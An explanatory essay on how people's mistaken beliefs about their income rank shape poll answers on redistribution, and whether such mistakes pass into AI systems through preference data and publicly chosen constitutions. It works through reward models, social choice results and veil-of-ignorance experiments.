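A simpler design asks about only two situations. As a participant, a respondent says which tax rate she wants in her own country. As a spectator, she chooses one for another country with the same incomes, where she does not live and pays nothing. Combining this with an information treatment produces four answers. For the person with an income of 30 who gives her own gain a weight of 0.2, they are:

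| | Before learning the true mean | After learning it |
|---|---|---|
| As participant | 26.9% | 29% |
| As spectator | 30% | 30% |

Before she learns the mean, her participant answer is 3.1 points below the rate she considers fair. Learning it removes the 2.1 points that came from her mistake. The remaining point comes from self-interest based on her true position. If her spectator answer had also changed, that would mean a false belief about other people's incomes had influenced her view of what is fair.

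A person asked for all four answers might again try to make them consistent, so a cautious researcher would ask a separate group for each answer. That requires a large survey. If individual answers typically lie 20 points from the average, reliably detecting a difference of 2 points between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each, or 6,400 for all four. An ordinary national poll, with about a thousand respondents, could detect only much larger effects.

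Spectators' answers also have weaknesses. When their choices cost them nothing, spectators may be more generous than they would be with their own money. In the Brown University experiment, most spectators did have to pay to raise the tax. It is also unclear whether people asked about an imaginary country stop thinking about their own. The difference between participants' and spectators' answers therefore probably underestimates how much people's own stakes matter.

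### Reporting the raw and the corrected answer

The easiest improvement is to ask respondents where they think they stand and what they earn, and to publish these answers next to the policy results. Readers could then see whether support comes mainly from people who have misjudged their position. They still couldn't tell from these answers alone how people would respond if told their true position, for the same reason that the regression on rank error can mislead.

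Guessing one's rank can change later answers, as it did in the Spanish experiment. Asking for the guess after the policy questions would prevent this. But if the pollster also wants to correct people's guesses, she needs to collect them first. Haaland and colleagues consider these prior beliefs crucial for seeing who responds to the information and how. She could ask a random part of the sample to guess their rank at the start, and the rest at the end.

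A pollster who has done all this could report that the median respondent wants a tax of 27% as things stand, 29% after reading a page of facts, and 30% for a country other than their own. The first figure is the best guide to how people would vote next week. The second indicates what they would support if they understood the tax, and the third is the closest to a shared view of fairness. Publishing the raw and corrected figures together shows how much the pollster changed and how much the raw answer depends on a mistake. Politicians will quote whichever figure suits them, but they already do this with competing polls.

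### Who chooses the facts?

Every figure except the raw one depends on what someone chose to tell people. In the five-person society, a pollster could truthfully tell the person with an income of 30 either that she is exactly in the middle or that she earns a quarter less than the average. The first statement might lead her to think that redistribution would neither help nor hurt her, while the second implies that a 25% tax would be best for her.

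Page and Shapiro saw this problem in everyday news coverage. They found that experts and commentators on television were associated with very large changes in public opinion, and asked who funds these experts, who trains them and who decides which ones get heard. They also suspected that American news leaned toward business, the government in power and the status quo. If they were right, poll respondents have already heard facts selected by someone else, so telling them nothing does not make a poll neutral.

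But a pollster's selection is more deliberate, and respondents often have only a minute to assess it. A pollster who used the persuasive slide from the estate-tax experiment instead of the plain one would report far more hidden support for the tax and attribute all of it to better information. Haaland and colleagues recommend short, neutral wording and asking people at the end whether they found the information credible and accurate. Those questions can show that people distrusted the source, but not that a source they trusted left something out.

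Supporters and opponents of a tax could each write a page of facts, with every statement checked for accuracy. The pollster would then give one page to a random third of respondents, the other page to another third, and both pages to the rest. If the median rate were close to 29% in all three groups, it would matter little who had chosen the facts. If the supporters' page produced 40% and the opponents' page 15%, the pollster would have two informed answers and no good reason to publish only one.

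## Does misjudged position reach AI systems trained on preference data?

A pollster can ask respondents where they think they stand relative to others, but developers who collect preference data usually learn much less about the people who supply it. A rater reads a question and two answers from a language model (an AI system that produces text), then marks the answer she thinks is better. The record usually contains the question, the answers and her choice, but not what she believed about herself.

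### From comparisons to scores

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is assumed to be

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

This is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other answers, A's score ends up about 0.41 higher than B's.

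Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this step can magnify small differences. Suppose the model used to give answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A by 60–40. With a strong penalty, training might lead the model to give A 60% of the time. If developers cut the penalty to a fifth of that strength, the model would give A 88% of the time.

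Suppose a user asks whether it is a good idea to raise income tax and share the revenue equally among all households. Answer A stresses what poorer households would gain, and answer B stresses what taxpayers would lose. One rater, the woman in Buenos Aires who puts her rank at 60% when it is 30%, expects to lose money from the tax, so she finds B more convincing and chooses it. Her choice is recorded in the same way as that of a rater who opposes the tax on principle.

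Suppose 100 people rate this pair, and each chooses the answer they think favors their own income. Sixty would gain from the tax. If all 100 knew whether they would gain or lose, A would lead by 0.41. But if 15 of the 60 think they would lose, and 3 of the other 40 think they would gain, only 48 choose A, and B leads by 0.08. Training would then make the model give B more often.

Real raters probably care much less about their own position, as the tax experiments suggest. If only a fifth of these mistakes changed anyone's choice, about 58% would still prefer A, and A would lead by about 0.31. The task may weaken the effect further. Developers ask the rater which answer is better, not which tax she wants, so she may reject an answer she agrees with because it is badly written. She is also judging advice to someone else, so she is partly a spectator.

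### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data used to fit the scores. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

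Suppose that 80% of the students are rich, and that reading about the grant lowers each rich student's benefit by 1 unit and raises each poorer student's by 20. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per student, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. A comparison shows which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from such data, however many comparisons it has.

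They did not discuss mistaken beliefs about income rank, but such beliefs fit their definition. If a quarter of the poorer students wrongly think their families earn too much to qualify, they may also mark the information as useless. The information then loses 85% of its comparisons, and its score falls further.

Their main result is that when a single set of scores has to fit raters who disagree, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each answer.

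In the five-person society of the previous section, incomes are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90. Suppose these five people rate three answers, which recommend a tax of 40%, a tax of 20% and no tax. Each person prefers whichever answer would leave them with the most money. If they know the true mean income, they give these points:

| Points from the person who earns | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
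| Answer recommending 40% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Answer recommending 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Answer recommending no tax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The fitted scores are about 0.27 for the 20% answer, 0 for the 40% answer and −0.27 for no tax. Suppose each person has the mistaken belief about the mean described in the previous section. Only the person with 30 changes her ranking. She moves the 40% tax to last place because she thinks it would leave her worse off than no tax. The 40% and no-tax answers swap scores, so the model learns to favor no tax over a 40% tax.

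The 20% answer ranks first overall either way. Only one person puts it first, but nobody puts it last, and a Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers. A mistaken belief about position may therefore do less damage when raters can choose a compromise than when they see only two opposing answers.

### What later research has added

The result can also depend on which answers developers include. Suppose three of five raters prefer an answer opposing a tax to one supporting it, and the other two prefer the reverse. The opposing answer gets the higher score. Developers then add a clumsier version of the supporting answer, which all five raters rank just below the original. The opposing answer now gets 6 points, but the original supporting answer gets 7 and wins, although no rater has changed their mind about the tax. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers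 with many near-copies.

Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority choice. Training then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. The answer against the tax would win again, since three of five raters prefer it to both of the others. According to the same survey, real reward models also cannot give every answer an independent score, so they can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

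*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained on pooled choices affects each rater's welfare as if it answered every question by picking a rater at random and following her choice. This holds if the questions in training resemble those in use and a fixed list of features captures people's preferences. So the makeup of the rater pool determines whose preferences count, and by how much. A mistake that half the raters make would have about as much influence as those raters do.

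Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose training that keeps every person's welfare above a chosen minimum. They tested it on data that included 2,387 people's choices between language-model answers. Ordinary pooled training left some of these people worse off than random answers would have, and the minimum prevented this. But the method infers welfare from people's choices, so if the woman in Buenos Aires wrongly prefers the answer against the tax, the method counts that answer as a benefit to her.

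Other methods are designed to detect disagreement that a single score would hide. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose one that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. By one version's estimate, hidden context accounted for 47% of the variation in scores in the mixed data, compared with 11% in the helpfulness data alone and 23% in the harmlessness data alone.

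On a tax question, the same method might show that raters disagree, but it could not show whether the cause is different values or different beliefs about their incomes. It would also miss an error that everyone shares, such as an underestimate of top incomes, because such an error causes no disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to work out which types of preference exist in a population, but this would still not reveal which types rest on a mistake.

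### How much of the chain has evidence behind it

Misjudged position can affect an AI model only if raters misjudge where they stand, the mistake changes which answers they prefer, and training passes the change on to the model. Surveys have shown that people in several countries misjudge their income rank, but raters may differ from the people surveyed. Tax experiments suggest that such mistakes change raters' choices, but this is an inference, and the effects in those experiments were mostly small. The evidence that training passes the change on is stronger. It comes from proofs about idealized training and from a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

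Most preference data probably do not concern income. Raters compare code, summaries, recipes and jokes, and a mistake about their income rank has no obvious bearing on which piece of code they prefer. It could matter for questions about taxes or benefits, and perhaps for advice on student aid, rent or asking for a raise. Even then, any effect on the final model also depends on the text it learned from earlier and on any other training the developer uses.

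A developer would need each rater's income and perceived rank to measure the effect. Some datasets record which choices came from the same person, which let Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate preferences for each of their 2,387 raters. It is unclear whether any public dataset also records where raters think they rank.

### Separating values from mistakes

More comparisons from the same rater would not solve the problem by themselves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the causes of behavior into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her mistakes. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

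The woman who chose the answer against the tax may have misjudged her rank, may object on principle, or may want to lose money and consistently fail to do so. The last explanation is absurd, but her behavior alone cannot rule it out. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior also fails. One of the simplest explanations of any behavior is that the person wants to do exactly what she does, which makes mistakes impossible. Reversing both the wants and the planner in an explanation gives another that is about as simple, in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. A realistic account is more complicated because it has to specify which mistakes she makes and how large they are.

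An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation alone cannot supply. For tax questions, two modest assumptions would help a lot: that people usually try to get what they want, and that they sincerely report what they believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs as one source of error but do not discuss recording them. Under these two assumptions, a record of the woman's belief about her rank would narrow the possible explanations for her choice. If she correctly says her rank is 30%, a mistake about rank cannot explain her choice, but if she says 60%, it might. To find out, the developer could correct her and show her the two answers again, as in the survey experiments.

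Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, would rather have AI systems work with people's reasons. They point out that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in preference data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They also argue that attempts to correct preferences depend on judgments from outside the data, such as what counts as full information. Reasons would help to separate the woman in Buenos Aires from someone who opposes taxes on principle, but the Danish experiment suggests that even a sincere appeal to fairness can depend on where a person thinks she stands.

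### Asking about outcomes instead

Another approach is to ask questions that people can answer without working out what a policy would do. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare results for the whole system, then used an algorithm to find a policy that would achieve the results they preferred.

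Each question showed two sets of six results, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients and the distance hearts had to travel. The 26 participants came from academic communities and answered about 40 questions each. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each result. On average, years of life gained received 37% of the weight, waiting-list survival 28% and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients 9%.

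The algorithm then searched for a policy that scored well on these weights. In a simulation based on real patients and donors from 2019, its policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the current US policy. However, giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement did not require such a detailed account of people's values.

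The same approach could remove some mistakes about taxes. The person with 30 in the five-person society ranked a 40% tax below no tax because she had the mean wrong. Suppose a researcher shows her the five incomes that each policy would produce:

| Income before tax | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a 20% tax | 15.2 | 23.2 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 79.2 |
| After a 40% tax | 18.8 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 42.8 | 66.8 |

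Without knowing the mean or her rank, she can see that a 40% tax would leave her with 30.8, slightly more than she has now. But she may still choose selfishly, because she can find her own income in the table.

Someone also has to calculate the outcomes, and economists disagree about how much less people would work if taxes rose. A table of incomes could therefore contain the researcher's mistake in place of the respondent's. The heart study avoids part of this problem because participants compared hypothetical results, and the weights can still be used if the predictions improve. But it did not test whether questions about outcomes reduce the effect of misjudged position, and its 26 participants cannot represent the American public.

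The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices in words, and thirteen did. Language models that read these explanations predicted the participants' later choices correctly at most 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the simple weights. The explanations did not improve predictions in this small test, though written reasons may still reveal mistakes.

### Whose views do language models express?

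If raters' circumstances affect trained models, the models' answers might resemble those of particular groups. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites research in which models trained on human feedback agreed most with liberal, high-income and well-educated respondents. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' default answers disproportionately reflect the preferences of young, high-income people.

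A label such as "liberal" can hide large differences in a model's answers across topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same political scale as US voters, legislators and judges. Many looked moderate overall because strongly liberal answers on some issues offset strongly conservative answers on others, so a model's overall position is a poor guide to its answers about taxes.

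Research on how models divide things among people has mostly used small puzzles. In one example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), two people value three goods differently. One division gives each person 35 points of value but throws a good away. Another gives them 80 and 40. People often favor equal results in such puzzles, but four leading models from 2024 rarely proposed them. When given a list of divisions to choose from, however, two of the four consistently chose equal ones. A model's apparent view of fairness can therefore depend on whether it has to write an answer or pick one.

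Newer models are closer to people in some respects. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models and people ranked several standards of fairness in the same order. Both were most likely to call a division fair when nobody would prefer someone else's share. But most models called these divisions fair more often than people did, and were less likely than people to call a division fair if it met only a weaker standard.

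There is less evidence about incomes and public spending. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four openly available models about income distribution from behind a veil of ignorance. Some models' answers favored equality, while others favored a higher total or accepted more risk. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how four models would divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, notes that earlier research had studied such decisions only indirectly.

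A language model has no income and so no rank to misjudge, but giving it a role in the question can affect its answer. Hosseini and Khanna gave four models puzzles about dividing goods, and the answers of all four shifted when the model was made one of the recipients. Human answers to the same puzzles showed no statistically significant shift. Developers who want an impartial answer from a model may therefore need to avoid giving it a stake.

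None of these studies shows that raters' mistakes about their own position caused the views that models express. Models could resemble high-income respondents because well-off people write more of the training text, because developers recruit well-educated raters, or because of other training choices. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, because poorer raters who place themselves too high may undervalue answers that favor redistribution, while richer raters who place themselves too low may overvalue them. If most raters are well off, correcting their mistakes could make a model less favorable to redistribution.

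## Do written principles chosen by the public avoid the problem?

A developer can ask people which rules an AI model should follow instead of asking them to compare answers. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, the model revises its own answers using written principles, and a grading model later uses the same principles to decide which of two answers is better. A member of the public who helps choose the principles votes on a sentence such as "The AI must be fair and impartial" rather than comparing two answers about a tax, so she has less reason to think about her own income.

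### Rules and cases

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues argue in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) that principles are easier to understand than a large set of separate choices, so the public can debate and endorse them. A principle can also settle in advance how to weigh conflicting values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that raters' preferences may shape how a model treats people quite unlike the raters. If those preferences are written as a rule, the people affected can at least read it and object.

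Developers can combine the two approaches. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests having raters justify each ranking by how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The woman in Buenos Aires would then have to give a reason for rejecting the answer that favors a tax, and the list would probably not include "it would cost me money." But she could still say that the other answer is fairer and sincerely believe it.

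People's judgments of a rule may also depend less on their own position because a rule covers many cases. Suppose an AI system settles disputes between buyers and sellers, and a proposed rule would move $1 from the seller to the buyer in each dispute. Someone who expects to be the buyer in half of her disputes expects no net gain or loss from the rule, so she can judge it by whether it is fair.

This works only if people change sides from one case to the next. Suppose another rule moves $1 from the richer household to the poorer one in each dispute, and the woman in Buenos Aires has ten disputes with randomly chosen households. Seven in ten households are richer than hers, so she can expect to gain $7 and lose $3. But she thinks only four in ten are richer, so she expects to gain $4 and lose $6. She therefore votes against a rule that would leave her $4 better off on average. Her income rank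 is much the same in every dispute, so her mistake about it applies to all ten.

People may also agree on a principle because it is too vague to favor anyone. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, discusses an analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words mean and how to apply them. For example, some people think fairness is only about how a decision is made, while others think it is also about who ends up better off. Rich and poor households can both vote for a fair AI and still disagree about whether a particular tax is fair. With a constitution, the model answers that question instead of the voters, and its answer depends on what else it has learned.

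### Gabriel's case for a veil

Gabriel, who works at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argues that because reasonable people disagree about morality, building AI on a single moral theory would impose it on everyone who rejects it. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. He considers using principles that people already share, such as human rights, combining people's views by voting, and asking what people would choose for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

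He expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want to keep opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose from it. In a strong version of this objection to large gaps, AI would have to bring the greatest benefit to the people who have least. Applied worldwide, this means nobody could call an AI system aligned with human values until it benefited the world's poorest people. Harsanyi's chooser, however, would accept a small loss for the worst-off if it brought large enough gains to others.

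Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that distributive justice applies to AI systems because they already help decide who gets bail, a loan, insurance or public housing. When a system has that much influence on people's lives, he argues, it must meet the same standards as other major institutions. Its owners must justify it with reasons that citizens can accept despite their moral differences, and not just with private goals. Any inequality it produces must work to the advantage of the worst-off.

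### Harvesting trees with an AI assistant

Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested whether people choose such principles behind a veil of ignorance. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, each in their own field, and the fields ranged from sparse to dense. Each tree harvested from a participant's field added to their bonus. An AI assistant would also collect trees, and each participant chose the principle it would follow.

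One principle was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. The other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players whose fields were dense with trees. About half the participants, selected at random, knew which field they had when they chose a principle. The others chose behind a veil, without knowing their field until afterward.

The researchers reported the difference between the two groups as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't. For example, if 40% of people who know their field choose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means about 63% do so behind the veil.

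| Study | Participants | Setting | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game with a moving assistant | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

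In the first four studies, the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off. Studies 2 and 3 give the best estimates of the size of this effect, because they were preregistered and far larger than the others. Study 1's estimate of 9.3 is probably too high.

### Keeping a principle when it costs something

After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They focused on people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them with the new field. In studies 1 to 3, these people were more likely to keep their principle if they had first chosen it behind the veil, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference.

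In study 2, 66% of the veil group kept the principle of helping the worst-off once it worked to their disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. For the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, the shares were 29% and 33%. The veil was therefore associated with greater loyalty to helping the worst-off, but not to whichever principle people had chosen.

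Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people will still endorse a choice made behind the veil once they know their position. But much of the gap could arise even if the veil changed nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of every 100 people always want to help the worst-off, and the other 70 do whatever helps themselves. If all 100 know they have a sparse field, they all choose to help the worst-off, but only 30 still do so when they get a dense one, a rate of 30%. Behind the veil, the 30 committed people choose the same principle, and perhaps 25 of the other 70 choose it as insurance. If 30 of these 55 keep it when they get a dense field, the rate is about 55%. The rate is higher because fewer self-interested people chose the principle in the first place. The second round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by keeping their principle.

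Seven in ten of the people who had known they had a sparse field and had chosen to help the worst-off gave up that principle when it no longer helped them. Their own position still mattered a great deal, even though they were choosing general principles rather than judging individual cases.

### Fairness, caution and wording

The researchers also asked participants to explain their choice. In study 1, among people behind the veil, mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in which principle they chose, by one statistical measure. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and position on a liberal–conservative scale for 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, not by making them cautious.

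This comparison is biased toward fairness as the explanation. People explained their choices afterward, and "fair" is a natural word for helping the most disadvantaged players, whatever the motive. The risk questions were about people's general attitudes, which may not reflect how they felt about this harvest. One participant explained that, not knowing which field was coming, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could describe concern for others or a wish to avoid the worst outcome.

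Study 4 raises the same doubt. Its participants knew that the other three players were computer programs, so they could not help anyone by choosing the more equal principle. The veil still made them more likely to choose it. Some may have treated the bots fairly out of habit, since mentions of fairness still accounted for 29.8% of the variation. But these participants were in much the same situation as Hörisch's students who chose alone, and those students also gave up money to insure themselves.

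In the other four studies, the researchers told participants that they were playing with people, but the other players were also bots. This matters little if participants believed the researchers. However, each participant had already completed at least 200 online studies, and some may have suspected that the other players weren't real.

The neutral labels in study 5 left participants with only charts of what each player would get under each principle. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality, in which case written principles have an advantage over bare outcomes. The descriptive labels may also have influenced the choice, because one named the people who needed help and the other didn't mention who would go without. Or study 5 may have been too small. Study 4, with about as many participants, could not distinguish an odds ratio of 2 from one of 10,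 so study 5 could easily have missed an effect as large as that in study 2.

The experiment's main limitation for studying misjudged position is that participants had accurate information. Those who knew their field knew it exactly, and the researchers had taught everyone how each principle would divide the assistant's help. Nobody had to guess their rank from a few neighboring fields. A person who wrongly believed she had a dense field would probably choose like someone who really had one, but the experiment didn't test this.

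Weidinger and colleagues called for studies in other countries and with more principles, including one that combines a guaranteed minimum with a large total. That principle was the favorite of the groups that Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey studied in 1987. Later, Dong, Ma and colleagues put language models rather than people behind the veil, and AI companies asked the public for principles without hiding people's own positions from them.

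### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked the American public to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 adults representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. The organizers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilot studies had often submitted nonsense.

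Participants saw the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and voted to agree, disagree or pass on proposed rules. They could then add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial rules, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 statements.

They combined the votes in a way meant to protect minorities. Software sorted participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. Each statement then received the score

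P(agree | A) × P(agree | B),

where each term is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. A statement that 85% of both groups support scores about 0.72. One that everybody in group A and 60% of group B support scores only 0.60, even if group A is much larger. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded the rest as 75 instructions for choosing between two answers.

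About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and declined to answer political survey questions more often.

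### Which principles concern distribution?

Hardly any of the 75 public principles concern who should get what. Several call for equal treatment, one for the model to encourage "the common good", and one for it to accept people of all economic backgrounds. None deals with income, taxes or public services. Anthropic's own constitution came slightly closer to these subjects, with a principle that included respect for people's rights to healthcare and an adequate standard of living.

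The public could vote on such questions. The researchers' starting rules included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two groups disagreed about them. A rule to prioritize the needs of marginalized communities is also missing from the final list.

The scoring method therefore did little to correct people's mistakes about their own position. It removed most of the principles that such mistakes could affect, along with any honest disagreement about them. If a user asks the resulting model about a tax, the answer depends on general instructions to be balanced and accurate, and on whatever the model learned elsewhere.

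Mistakes could still decide which statements pass. Suppose 90% of group A support a rule that favors poorer users, and 84% of group B would support it if they knew their own income rank. The rule would score 0.756 and pass. If 5% of group B oppose it only because they think they are richer than they are, support in that group falls to 79% and the score to 0.711, so the rule fails. A mistake in a small group can matter as much as one in a large group, because the formula weights both groups equally.

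The researchers told participants that the chatbot might have a significant effect, but told them nothing about their own place in society. They considered income only when recruiting participants. A sample that matches the country's incomes gives poor people their share of the votes, but those votes also reflect their mistakes about where they rank.

A principle about distribution might also have had little effect on the trained model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same experiment, explains that the researchers trained both models on the same user requests. They thought this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the requests. For example, a rule about fair taxes would have no effect if no training request involved taxes.

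Some critics object to letting a majority of participants decide for everyone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule over people who may disagree. The product formula softens this objection only for minorities large and distinct enough to form one of the groups that the software detects. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the principles governing AI need democratic authorization. Anthropic now uses a document that it presented, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), as its own vision for Claude's values and behavior.

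### OpenAI starts from cases

OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, when it consulted the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each person saw five to 20 user requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants did not read the Model Spec or vote on principles.

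OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. The company adopted some, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

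The public's principles in this case came from judgments about individual answers, so they could carry over any mistakes behind those judgments. For example, a participant who disliked an answer about welfare because she overestimated her income could have contributed to a general rule she never saw.

The written criteria make it easier to see what people had in mind. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of them in *CoVal*, covering 986 requests. One request asked whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. One criterion was that the model should treat the loss of incentives to work as a serious possibility. Another was that it should consider a payment that would keep people from starving but not cover all their bills, so they would still have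 a reason to find a job.

That last criterion is a distributional preference, and someone's view of it could depend on whether she expects to need the payment or to pay for it. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter set, with up to four compatible and highly rated criteria for each request. Under the short set for basic income, the model should discuss how a payment that covers only the bare necessities can preserve the incentive to work. The researchers acknowledge that the short sets often reflect the dominant views among participants.

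In a follow-up study, 982 participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people want, but they don't show whether people would still want it after learning their income rank. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having told participants their rank.

### Marking what people disagree about

A constitution can record the public's disagreements. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for national AI models, with Denmark as its example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include the minority's version alongside the main one.

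A disagreement would count as contested only if it persisted after informed deliberation, belonged to a social group and not just to scattered individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The woman in Buenos Aires could not have her objection recorded if it rested only on a mistake about her rank, but people who still opposed the tax after learning their rank could, if they formed a recognizable group.

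The procedure handles false disagreement better than false agreement. If rich and poor people both think they are near the middle, they may accept the same rule about taxes because each group expects it to suit people like themselves. The body would mark the rule as settled, and nobody would have to check whether people would still agree if they knew their actual rank. It would be safer to tell people their rank before they vote on any rule about distribution, including those that seem uncontroversial.

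Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their procedure and found that it withstood bad intent from half of the citizens, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. Honest mistakes are a different threat because people acting in good faith can share them.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives principles from people's reasons and values, and evaluates them on criteria including generality, fairness and consensus. A 2026 Noema article, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, calls for a global consultation through the largest AI platforms, because in-person assemblies would take too long. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June, but consulting even that many people would not cancel out a shared tendency to see themselves as middle class.

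The public's principles also affect a model only if its developer uses a document of written principles. In August 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify values for training.

### A judge with no income

If people can't forget their own position behind a veil, perhaps a language model could choose the principles, since it has no income, family or nationality. It has also learned from text by and about people in many circumstances. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model might approach impartiality by combining many identities instead of removing identity, as Rawls tried to do, and calls this combined perspective a "view from everywhere".

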